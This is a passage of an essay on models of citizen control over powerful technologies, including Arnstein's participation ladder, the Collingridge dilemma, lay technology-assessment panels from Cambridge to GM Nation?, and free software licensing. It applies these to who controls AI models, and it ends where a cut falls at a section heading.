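# Models of citizen control over powerful technologies and their application to AI

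## What citizen control means and what there is to control

Citizen control of a technology is power over it held by people outside both the state and the firms that own it. Since the 1970s, people have pursued that power in four main ways. Panels of lay people have heard from experts and then given their own judgement on new technologies. Programmers have written free software, which every user may run, study, change and share. Hacktivists have used computing skills, lawfully or not, for political ends. Communities have governed shared resources, from fisheries to an online encyclopaedia, under rules they made themselves. All these approaches are hard to apply to artificial intelligence, because building an advanced system takes money, chips and data that few organisations have.

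Citizen control covers four powers over a technology, which are to inspect it, change it, refuse it, and decide its direction. This is a working division, not an established typology. A car owner who lifts the bonnet, or pays an independent mechanic to do it, has the power to inspect. A cyclist who fits different gears without asking the manufacturer has the power to change. Anyone can refuse to own a smartphone, though refusing gets harder once the bank, the employer and the bus company all assume that everybody carries one. Residents can decide the direction of street lighting if they have a binding vote on where the lamps go and how long they stay on, a power they don't get from being able to see the wiring plan or draw their curtains.

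These powers depend on other people to very different degrees. The cyclist needs only a spanner, but the residents depend on the council to carry out what they voted for. Most of the trouble with "participation" starts with that dependence.

### The ladder of participation

The best-known measure of the power to decide comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks what officials called participation in three federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods by how much power residents had over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to one of these programmes, Model Cities. Her ladder has eight rungs, grouped into three bands.

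| Rung | Band | What happens | Case from the 1960s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents run a programme, both its policy and its management | A farmers' marketing cooperative in Alabama, under a board that its members elected |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold the dominant say over a plan | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation with 11 of 21 board seats |
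| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone | A Philadelphia residents' council with 5 of 11 seats and the right to review every plan |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents advise, and officials keep the right to decide | A few hand-picked poor residents on a public board |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | Attitude surveys and public hearings |
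| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information flows one way, often late | A highly technical lecture on playground costs in Providence |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials treat powerlessness as a fault in the residents | Child-care classes for a father whose baby had died after a hospital sent them home |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Residents lend their names to a plan already made | Advisory committees that promoted urban renewal |

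Arnstein accepted that consultation, the rung where officials ask people for their opinions, can be a legitimate step. But on its own, she wrote, it "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account". Officials can show that they asked, but residents gain nothing they can enforce. People's answers also depend on which options they know about. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suggested that they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that a free health insurance plan was possible.

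Of the first 75 Model Cities, about fifteen reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and in all but one of these it happened because residents angrily demanded it. No Model City met Arnstein's test for full citizen control, because federal law left final approval with the city council. Control over money mattered as much as seats on decision-making boards. In New Haven, the neighborhood corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, which allowed it to hire its own planners.

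The ladder is a simplification, as its inventor said. Neither residents nor officials form a single bloc, and real programmes might need 150 rungs. The ladder also measures only one of the four powers. A programmer who alters free software fits on no rung, since nobody had to let her take part. But the ladder's point about where authority comes from does carry over. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) illustrates it with UTOPIA, a Scandinavian workplace design project in which workers' participation counted because a trade union, independent of the employer, backed a legal agreement. The paper argues that designers of computer systems largely lost this point when they turned the ladder into a checklist.

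### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a group with real authority over a technology has no good time to use it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

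*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) works through Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to alter the design and use of cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are easy to list but hard to change, because other technologies have grown up around the car and would have to change with it. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

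Collingridge's remedy was to give up on prediction and choose technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. He called such choices corrigible. He drew on cases such as high-rise housing, nuclear power and the US space shuttle to identify the signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, large capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He also thought that learning by trial and error required rival interest groups to share power, each with a veto, so dispersed control is part of the remedy. But as Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to determine who counts as affected, or how those people would gain any influence.

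Croy found a deeper problem, which is that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much of that ability is worth paying for. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have priced a system for monitoring it either. So the remedy needs some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. This objection seems right, though it counts more against a universal rule than against the modest version Croy settles on, which is to keep some correctable options among those under development.

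The dilemma is also less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews several decades of experience and finds that industrial democracies brought much pollution under control and made civil aviation and even nuclear power far safer than critics in the 1970s expected. Regulators did best where the mechanism of harm was already familiar, or where the danger came from a few facilities with competent operators. They did worse with capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI looks much more like one of these capabilities, since the same model can draft letters and write computer code.

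### How an AI model is made, and who decides

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers use a training procedure to find these numbers instead of writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of training.

In the first stage, developers and hired workers gather huge amounts of data from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The developer decides what to include. The workers who label examples do much of the labour but do not set the rules, and the people who wrote the original texts usually have no say in what is included. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) objects to this and argues that data is a social product which communities should own and manage together.

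The next stage is pre-training, the long first round of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts its weights slightly after each mistake to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer decides what to build and when to start. If it rents the chips, their owner decides whom to rent them to. Hardly anyone else can enter at this stage, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

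A pre-trained model has broad knowledge but little polish, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or rewarding the kinds of answer they want. Often people rate the model's answers, and the training shifts it towards the ones they prefer. The developer decides whom to ask, what to ask them and how much weight to give their ratings. Some developers also write a "constitution", a document of principles for the model's conduct. *Living constitutions* (2026) criticises the usual practice of writing the document once and fixing it at training time. Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training, so in principle anyone who holds a copy of the weights can make these decisions again.

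Finally, the developer turns the model into a product and runs it for users. It adds an interface, perhaps web access, and filters that block some requests and answers. The choice that matters most to outsiders is whether the developer publishes the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight", or keeps them and lets people send requests to its servers. Other companies may build on the model, and they decide where to use it, for instance in a customer-service chatbot. Individual users decide whether to use it and what to ask. After release, the developer collects feedback and updates the system based on its own interpretation of that feedback.

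Building a leading AI model takes heavy capital and specialised infrastructure, which Collingridge saw as warning signs of inflexible technology. Correcting a model, however, is fairly cheap for whoever holds the weights. A closed model can therefore be quite easy for its owner to correct but almost impossible for anyone else to change.

### Access without control

Someone who uses a chatbot every day has access to AI and very little control over it. She can stop using it, but she cannot examine the training data, alter the weights or vote on the next version. Mushkani and colleagues place her in the lowest of four tiers adapted from Arnstein, that of consumers who use a service and may fill in an optional survey. They want people to have a "power right", an entitlement to help shape the aims and acceptable risks of AI systems.

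More elaborate forms of public input often give people little more influence. *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism when they create no enforceable right of influence. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), frameworks for governing AI call for documentation and impact assessments but rarely include a mechanism linking what a community said to a change in the system. This is an old complaint about consultation, but it applies more strongly to AI because a user of a closed model can seldom tell whether anyone acted on her feedback, while a resident of New Haven could at least go and see whether the clinic had opened.

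Downloadable weights give people some control over an AI model. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that training requires thousands of processors, while some finished models can run on an ordinary laptop. A person with the weights can run and modify her own copy, but her ability to inspect it is more limited. Meta released Llama 2 without its training data or training code, so outsiders could examine the finished model but not how it was made. Having the weights also gives her no say in what the developer builds next.

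### The objection from knowledge and representation

Critics of citizen control usually argue that lay people do not understand complicated technology well enough to make decisions about it, and that they do not need to, because they already elect governments that can hire experts.

The standard reply to the first claim is that people know things about their own lives that experts do not. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents, whose local shops overcharged them, needed lessons in being better consumers. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* cites similar research on sanitation in Brazilian cities and irrigation in Taiwan, where involving local people made services more effective.

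Experts have failings too. Genus and Stirling describe the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure. Collingridge concluded that institutions should expect experts to disagree and stop treating any one of them as neutral.

These replies rest on local knowledge, which supports a lay voice on where a school or a welfare office should use AI, but much less clearly on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Farmers know their own canals, and the mistake the Denver residents corrected was about their neighbourhood, not engineering. Nobody knows the inside of a large AI model in that way. For technical questions, Arnstein argued that residents need enough money to hire, and dismiss, their own technicians. Without it, they end up like the people at the Providence meeting, who endorsed four playgrounds for the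 white district and two for the black one after an explanation that most of them did not understand.

The claim about representation was already disputed in the 1960s. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that elected city councils represent the community. Adam Walinsky replied with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people with one high school and twice the national rate of infant mortality. The district got its first member of Congress in 1968, and only after a lawsuit. Recent polls also cast doubt on the claim. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* reports that more than 80 per cent of Americans think elected officials do not care what people like them think.

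But a poll like that shows discontent with elected bodies. It doesn't show that citizens' bodies would represent people better, and some have not. In 1968 federal staff found that the residents active in most Model Cities programmes came disproportionately from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent revealed little about what the unemployed or the young thought. *Living constitutions* concedes that AI raises a related problem, because whoever designs a participatory procedure makes choices that no electorate has authorised. Arnstein listed further arguments against community control, including higher cost and the risk that residents gain control of an institution without the money to make it succeed. The second argument would also apply to any citizens' body that had authority over an AI model but no engineers.

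One weakness in the case for leaving AI to elected governments is that it assumes they can see what they are supposed to oversee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers, like the public, have only limited knowledge of how companies develop, test and safeguard most advanced models, and that the gap is widest for systems that companies use internally. Like its voters, a legislature with so little information lacks the power to inspect these systems, although it can pass a law that compels disclosure.

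## Lay panels that assessed new technologies, 1972 to 2012

At first, governments asked experts to judge new technologies in advance. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give its members early notice of the likely good and bad effects of new technologies. Lay people had little part in that work. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents for advice on a dispute among biologists. Lay people took part more regularly from 1987, when Denmark made lay panels a standard procedure that other countries copied.

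### Expert assessment for Congress

Members of Congress wanted their own experts because the president had many. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a member who complained in the 1972 debate that the executive agencies left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The agencies proposed many of the new technologies and supplied the experts who testified in favour of them.

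A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment. The office usually began a study when a committee chair asked for one. Staff worked with outside contractors and a panel of technical experts and interest groups, then sent the draft to reviewers. The finished report laid out options without recommending any. The office produced about 750 reports and papers, and it cost $21.3 million to run in 1995.

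That year Congress stopped funding the office as part of a wider effort to shrink government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, argued that the office duplicated what Congress's research service and auditors could do, though he admitted that it had done a good job. Critics had long complained about delays, since some reports took 18 months or more and arrived after the decisions they were meant to inform. Conservatives had also long thought the office biased, especially when it criticised President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Rush Holt, a congressman who defended the office, replied that the shield would not have worked as claimed and the office had said so. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) describes the saving as largely symbolic. Congress never repealed the founding law, so the office still legally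 exists.

People who knew the office disagree about whether it listened to the public. The political scientist David Guston writes in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (1998) that the office never managed to involve lay people regularly. One former staff member called such charges "outrageous". The two sides seem to have meant different things by "the public", because another former staff member described the participants as representatives of organised groups. People outside such groups had no obvious way to take part. Richard Sclove, who campaigned for citizens' panels, suggested that this may have left the office without a constituency to defend it in 1995. That is plausible but hard to test, because the office wrote for legislators and might have been little known to voters anyway.

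### The Cambridge review board

The Cambridge dispute concerned recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Harvard planned a special laboratory for it, and biologists disagreed about how dangerous an escaped altered microbe would be to people outside. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, released safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained such organisms. The city council held its first public hearing on the dispute the same day.

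The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts that high-school students sang "This Land Is Your Land" at the first hearing, and that a scientist who was there remembered an official dressed as the American flag. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous work, which needed P3 or P4 containment. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it also voted to set up an Experimentation Review Board. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months.

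James Sullivan, the city manager, had to decide who should sit on the board, and he explained his reasoning in a letter to the council on 6 August (Cambridge City Manager, 1976). Some people had urged him to mix supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he refused because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a board of biologists. He refused that too, because scientists had started the dispute and he doubted that he could find any without a settled view.

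Sullivan approached residents from different parts of the city and different backgrounds, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital board, a public health nurse and a member of a neighbourhood committee. The Harvard Crimson reported that he described his nine choices as laymen, but the city's health commissioner chaired the panel and another member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Sullivan wanted people with no stake in the research, a requirement that did not exclude people with medical knowledge. He chose the members himself, without drawing lots or advertising, a method that Arnstein's ladder gives good reason to distrust.

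The board had to answer a narrow question, whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge. It could ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory designs and reports from their safety committees. With Sullivan's approval, it could also hire scientific consultants. The board therefore had some power to inspect, but the council kept the power to decide.

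Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took about five. In early January 1977 it recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra local safeguards. Two leading Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work had impressed them. Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's success in educating itself. Praise from both sides is better evidence that the board did its work well than praise from supporters of the research alone, though neither man was a neutral judge of what residents should accept.

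In February the council made the proposals law (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). By December a new citizens' group, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, was monitoring the research under the council's authority. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three members of the old board advising the new committee on how to do this.

After the ordinance passed, Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Biogen, one of the first genetic-engineering companies, set up there in the early 1980s. Clear local rules may have helped, since companies knew early what the city would require. But companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the two effects are hard to separate. The case at least shows that a city could impose lay oversight and still attract a large industry.

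Much of the board's influence came from the moratorium. The delay hurt the universities more than the residents, and only the council could end it. The councillors had split 5–4, so they had good reason to accept an answer that scientists in both camps respected. They were also acting before anyone had built an industry around the technique, at the stage when, according to the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easier to control. The board did not recommend a permanent ban on the research, so it is unknown whether the councillors would have accepted one.

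### The Danish consensus conference

Denmark made the lay panel a regular institution, adapting a format from American medicine. In 1977 the NIH had begun holding "consensus development conferences", at which medical experts tried to agree on disputed treatments and tests. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up to assess technology and encourage public debate, kept the format but replaced the experts on the panel with lay citizens. It held its first consensus conference in 1987.

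The Board starts by choosing a socially contested topic that parliament may have to deal with. It helps select a steering committee, which structures the process. Then it advertises for volunteers and chooses a panel, usually of about fifteen people, with a mix of ages, occupations and education.

The panel meets for two preparatory weekends. Members read background material, get to know each other and, with a facilitator's help, write the questions for the conference. They also have a say in which kinds of expert to invite. This differs greatly from a public hearing, where officials set the question and residents respond.

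The conference is open to the public and lasts three or four days. Experts first address the panel's questions. On the second day the panel cross-examines all of them together. Sclove explains in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy* that this lets lay people play the experts off against one another instead of taking each talk on trust. The panel then withdraws to write its own report. Experts may point out factual mistakes, but the panel decides the conclusions and presents them in public. The Board then passes the report to parliament.

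The method's weakness is that its panels do not represent the population. People who answer an advertisement and give up several weekends are likely to be unusually civic-minded, and fifteen people would be too few to mirror a population even if the Board drew them by lot. One researcher whom Guston cites called representativeness the method's "Achilles' heel". A consensus conference can show what a varied group of people concludes after study, but it cannot measure how many people in the country would agree.

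Denmark had held sixteen consensus conferences, according to a count published in 1998, and other countries, including Argentina and South Korea, tried the method. At Australia's first, in March 1999, fourteen citizens considered gene technology in food (Hendriks 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*). But the encyclopaedia article *Consensus Conferences* concludes that no other country adopted the practice as thoroughly as Denmark.

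Simon Joss studied thirteen of the Danish conferences. Guston reports his findings that they contributed to debates within political parties and in parliament, and that legislation followed from the 1989 conference on human genome research. It is hard to know how much of that legislation parliament would have passed anyway.

### The first American consensus conference

The procedure was easier to copy than the link to parliament. The first consensus conference in the United States, on telecommunications and the future of democracy, took place at Tufts University, near Boston, on 2–4 April 1997. Private and academic groups organised it for about $64,000, with help from the National Science Foundation.

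Student volunteers found nine of the fifteen panellists by telephoning roughly 1,000 random numbers. The organisers recruited the other six through posters and community groups to make the panel more diverse. Each panellist received $100 a day for seven days, including two preparatory weekends. Sixteen experts spoke, seven of them from companies. The organisers could not afford to keep all the experts there throughout, so they dropped the joint cross-examination that Sclove valued. On the third day the panel presented a four-page statement.

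Guston evaluated the results by having his graduate students interview 37 people seven to nine months later, including fourteen of the fifteen panellists and most of the experts and organisers. The interviews covered four kinds of effect: on public decisions, on how policymakers thought, on what the experts and organisers learned, and on what lay people learned.

Nobody interviewed could name a law, regulation, budget or other public decision that the panel had changed. The three congressional staff members interviewed had all received the report, but none recalled learning anything about telecommunications policy from it or passing it beyond their immediate office. The organisers had intended the event mainly as a demonstration, so influencing policy was not their main aim. The panel had also chosen to avoid questions that were then before lawmakers, which left its members free to set their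 own agenda but meant that no official was waiting for their answer.

The effects on the panellists were larger. Nine of the fourteen said they learned "some" or "a lot" about telecommunications, and nine said they learned something about how policy is made. All fourteen said they would be very likely to take part again. Only four felt more able to influence public decisions, and five were dissatisfied with the final report, partly because they had to rush it.

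One organiser's story shows why experts and lay panels can disagree. He left the presentations convinced that there was no evidence that computers improved learning in schools, and that buying them would waste money. The panel wanted to connect every school, so he thought it had missed the point. Guston notes that the panellists may have heard the same fact but judged the spending by a different standard, or they may have distrusted the evidence. It is not possible to tell from the interviews which explanation is right.

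The study was careful but covered only one event. Most of its evidence about learning comes from self-reports collected months later, with no comparison group and no test beforehand. The finding about policy is stronger, because even the people who would most have liked to claim an effect could not identify one. Guston concluded that the concept had proved itself, and that holding more panels without working for an impact would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

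### Britain's GM Nation? debate

The British government held a much bigger exercise in 2003, when it had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It paid for a national debate called GM Nation?, which ran under an independent steering board from 3 June to 18 July, alongside separate reviews of the science and the economics. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues note in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (2006) that the government had promised to take lay views into account as well as those of its expert advisers.

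Nine preliminary workshops, eight of them with participants who were not active on the issue, helped to frame the questions. Anyone could then take part. An estimated 20,000 people attended open meetings, which included six large national events and more than 600 small local ones, and the organisers collected 36,553 questionnaires on paper and online.

The steering board knew that people who choose to attend a meeting about GM crops are not typical. So it also recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population, leaving out those already involved in the controversy, and put them in ten closed groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members filled in the same questionnaire both times. Between meetings, they researched the subject on their own and kept diaries.

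The Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* reports that just over half of the open participants wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. The recruited groups also opposed early commercial growing, but they wanted to delay it rather than abandon it, and were less sure of their views. Over the two weeks, these groups became more convinced that GM technology could bring medical benefits and more worried about its risks.

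This last result weakens the belief that people oppose a technology only because they don't understand it. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reported that the steering board went further and concluded that people's attitudes hardened the more they engaged with GM issues. But 77 people is a small sample for such a broad conclusion. There was also no matching group that did not study the subject, so the change could have come from newspaper coverage that summer as much as from deliberation. In a letter to *Nature*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend also challenged the board's use of these groups as proof that the activists spoke for everyone else. The organisers then played down that claim.

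A better check came from a survey after the debate, in which pollsters interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people at home. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. At least four in ten saw possible benefits for consumers and the environment, while 85 per cent thought that too little was known about long-term effects on health. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared these answers with the open questionnaires and concluded that the open responses did not fully represent British opinion, which was more ambivalent. The open debate therefore exaggerated how firmly people opposed GM food, but it correctly showed that more people opposed it than supported it, which they did by nearly three to one in the survey.

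*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) reports the official evaluation, which used observers, questionnaires, interviews and a study of the media as well as the survey. The evaluators found that participants enjoyed the main events and mostly thought them fair, but that there was too little time and the debate had only a minor influence on policy. They worked unpaid because the debate had no budget for an evaluation, and they received the organisers' list of objectives only after the first workshop. Several of those objectives were too vague to measure. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee also held an inquiry and, in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), judged the exercise innovative but a missed opportunity.

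### When panels changed decisions

These exercises seem to have had more effect when a body with the legal power to decide had committed itself to acting on the answer. The quality of the discussion explains little of the difference. The Cambridge council had frozen the research until it could settle the question, and Danish panels worked through a board that parliament had created to advise it. The Tufts panel impressed many of the experts who watched it, but it had no client, only a few personal contacts in Washington, and it changed no policy.

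GM Nation? is the awkward case because the British government commissioned the debate and promised to take the public's views into account, though this did not commit it to any particular action. When the report came out, Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, said she would reflect carefully on it alongside the scientific and economic reviews, according to FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*. European Union law also gave ministers little room to refuse a crop simply because the public disliked it. In March 2004 the government accepted one GM maize in principle and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, relying mainly on field trials of their effects on wildlife. A participant who had asked for delay could not tell what difference the debate had made.

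In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the council asked one question, had the authority to act on either answer, and had stopped the work in the meantime. By contrast, few British participants could have said what the government would do differently if they said no.

One weakness of this explanation is that politicians are more likely to commit themselves to a panel when they are already inclined to act, so the commitment may partly reflect their willingness rather than cause it. The evidence is also thin. Rowe and colleagues found only a few rigorous evaluations of public engagement, and success has no agreed definition. In *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?*, Scheufele (2011) still questioned whether public meetings were the right way to bring citizens into science policy.

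Lawmakers can end even a formal advisory link. The Danish government withdrew the Board of Technology's state funding in its budget for 2012, and parliament abolished the Board as a public body. Its staff continued their work through a non-profit foundation, which had no legal role as parliament's adviser and had to find clients and grants for its projects.

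## Free software and open source, 1983 to 2024

The Danish parliament could end its lay panels' official role because it had created that role. Free software gives people control that is harder to take away. Its developers give everyone permission to run, study, change and share a program, and they cannot withdraw that permission from anyone who keeps to its terms. Users don't need a council or a minister to act for them, but they need to know how to program or know somebody who does.

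### Who controls the program

Richard Stallman started the free software movement in 1983. He recalls in *The GNU Project* that when he joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab in 1971, its staff routinely shared their code. That habit was dying out by the early 1980s. His favourite example is a laser printer that Xerox gave the lab. He had altered the software of an older printer so that it told people when the paper jammed, but the new one came without readable code. A researcher who had the code refused to give him a copy, having promised to keep it secret.

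Stallman decided to write GNU, a complete operating system (the software that runs a computer's other programs) that anyone could copy and change. In a talk the GNU Project published as *GNU & The Free Software Foundation*, he described users of ordinary commercial software as "divided and helpless", divided because they are not allowed to share the program and helpless because they cannot see how it works or alter it.

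Stallman starts from the fact that a program determines what a computer does. Users who cannot read or change the program have to accept whatever its developer chose, which gives the developer power over them. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, Stallman calls this power unjust even when nobody abuses it, and adds that it tempts developers to do so. His example is Amazon's Kindle reader, which has a hidden function that lets the company erase people's books. Competition between developers would not solve the problem, because, as the GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?* puts it, "A choice of masters is not freedom."

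The claim about power is stronger than the claim about injustice. A developer can plainly change what millions of people's devices do. But people also give airlines and surgeons power over them, and most don't consider that unjust if there are rules and they can go elsewhere. Stallman would reply that software users, unlike passengers, can take control themselves without endangering anyone. That is true of a word processor, but less obviously true of the software in a car's brakes.

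The remedy is four freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* numbers them from zero because Stallman's group added the most basic one last. "Free" refers to liberty, so anyone may sell free software.

| Freedom | What every user may do | Power it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run the program for any purpose, or not at all | To refuse |
| 1 | Study the program and change it | To inspect and to change |
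| 2 | Pass on exact copies | To share what others can inspect and change |
| 3 | Pass on changed copies | To change it for other people too |

Freedoms 0 and 1 give each person control over her own copy. Freedoms 2 and 3 let a group exercise that control together, so people can use a programmer's repair that they could not have made themselves. None of the four lets users decide what the original developers do next. The GNU Project says that freedom 3 does not include a right to take part in someone else's project.

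### Why the source matters

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language that people can learn to read. Another program then translates it into an executable, a long series of numbers that a computer can run efficiently. In the source code of a tax program, a line might set the rate at 20 per cent, with a note explaining why. In the executable, that line becomes a few numbers among millions, and the note is gone. A skilled person can sometimes work out what an executable does, but this takes far longer than reading the source code.

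The free software definition requires access to the source, which it defines as the preferred form for making changes, meaning whatever the developers themselves edit. A company can't meet this requirement by publishing the executable or by scrambling the source to make it unreadable. The requirement later became hard to apply to AI models, whose developers work with data and weights as well as code.

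### How copyleft works

A company could improve a program whose source was public and sell the new version without its source, leaving its customers as dependent as before. Stallman used copyleft to prevent this. According to WatersTechnology's *Court case probes open-source licenses as movement stands at crossroads*, he was writing the first copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), in February 1989.

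Copyleft uses copyright against its usual purpose. By default, copyright forbids people to copy a program, change it or pass it on without the owner's permission. The GPL gives everyone that permission, on the condition that anyone who passes on a copy, changed or not, also offers the source code and the same freedoms. Anyone who breaks the condition loses the permission, and any further copying infringes copyright. Changed versions therefore stay free when people distribute them. The condition does not apply to people who change a program and keep it to themselves. Permissive free licences lack this condition and allow closed versions.

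All this depends on courts treating licence terms as conditions of the copyright permission. The Federal Circuit, an American appeals court, dealt with that question in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips that control model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied parts of it into a competing commercial program without including the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the company's changes, all of which the licence required.

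The trial court thought that this was at most a breach of contract, partly because the licence was "intentionally broad", according to a summary of the decision by Stanford CIS (2008), a law-school centre. That would have left Jacobsen with almost nothing, because the usual remedy for breach of contract is money to cover the loss, and both sides admitted that there might be no way to calculate a loss on a program he gave away. Under copyright law, a court can order the infringer to stop.

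The appeals court disagreed with the trial court because the licence granted its rights "provided that" users met the terms, and under California law those words normally create a condition. The judges also said that an author who charges nothing can still have an economic interest to protect, since free distribution can build the author's reputation and attract improvements from strangers. They sent the case back without finding that Katzer had infringed, and the parties settled in 2010. The licence in dispute was the Artistic License, which is looser than the GPL and in some circumstances lets people keep their changes closed. But the court's reasoning also applies to the GPL, which makes its permission conditional too.

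The right to a program's source code is less useful if the owner of a device cannot run a modified version on it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, bought a Vizio television that ran on Linux, the best-known free operating system, hoping to develop software for it that did not track viewers. It sued Vizio for the source code in 2021. heise online's *TV Software* reports that Vizio had repeatedly sent code that was incomplete or could not be compiled into a working program.

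In December 2025 the judge ruled that version 2 of the GPL, which covers Linux, does not require manufacturers to let people reinstall changed software, according to *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Baker Botts. Version 3, published in 2007, requires manufacturers to supply the information needed to do this. The Software Freedom Conservancy still maintains that manufacturers owe buyers the scripts used to install the original software. In February 2026 the judge left it to a jury to decide whether ordinary buyers can demand the source code at all. If they cannot, buyers have to rely on the programmers who hold the copyright to sue for them.

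### The split of 1998

In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish the source code of its web browser, which was losing market share to Microsoft's. Some programmers saw a chance to persuade other companies to do the same, and thought that talk of freedom and injustice would put executives off. At a meeting in California that February, Christine Peterson suggested the name "open source". Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens then founded the Open Source Initiative to promote it.

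The new open source group wanted companies to adopt a better way of making software. Raymond had argued that with enough people looking at the code, every bug will be easy for somebody to fix. Stallman wanted users to be free even when a closed program worked better. In a 2001 speech published as the GNU Project's *Free Software*, he complained that the press kept describing his work as open source, although his movement had done most of it before the term existed.

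Advocates of free software and open source disagreed more about reasons than about licences, since nearly all open-source programs also meet the free software definition. Their reasons lead to different conclusions about a television that runs Linux but blocks its owner's changes to the software. The manufacturer gets reliable software that it can build on cheaply, which is much of what open-source advocates promised business, but the owner gets none of the control that Stallman wanted users to have. Companies mostly preferred the open-source case, and their money helped free code spread much further than users' control over it.

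### How a fork limits leaders

Anyone unhappy with a free program's leaders may copy the code and develop it independently, which programmers call a fork. Leaders have a reason to listen to their contributors when they know those contributors can fork the program and leave.

Redis is a database that keeps information in a computer's fast memory, and many websites use it. Its developers released it under a permissive licence for about fifteen years. In March 2024 the company behind it, Redis Inc., moved new versions to more restrictive licences because large cloud companies were selling Redis as a service and, it said, giving too little back. The permissive licence allowed Redis Inc. to restrict new versions but not to withdraw permission for the old ones.

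Within about a week, several long-standing contributors had copied the last open version and continued it as Valkey, hosted by the Linux Foundation and backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle. Because Valkey began with the same code, websites could switch to it with little rewriting. Redis later added a copyleft licence as an option. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, writing as audreyt in *Software Freedom as Civic Care*, credits this outcome to the original choice of a licence that nobody could revoke. Competition from Valkey probably influenced the company's decision to add the copyleft licence, though the founder of Redis had also returned to the company and argued for it.

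This fork was unusually easy because the contributors already knew the code and some of the richest companies in the world wanted them to succeed. People who start a fork normally have to find new maintainers and persuade users to move, and they usually lose the project's name. Those who could use this fork against Redis Inc. were mostly professional engineers and their employers, and someone who only visited a website that used Redis would not have known about the dispute.

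### Who decides inside a project

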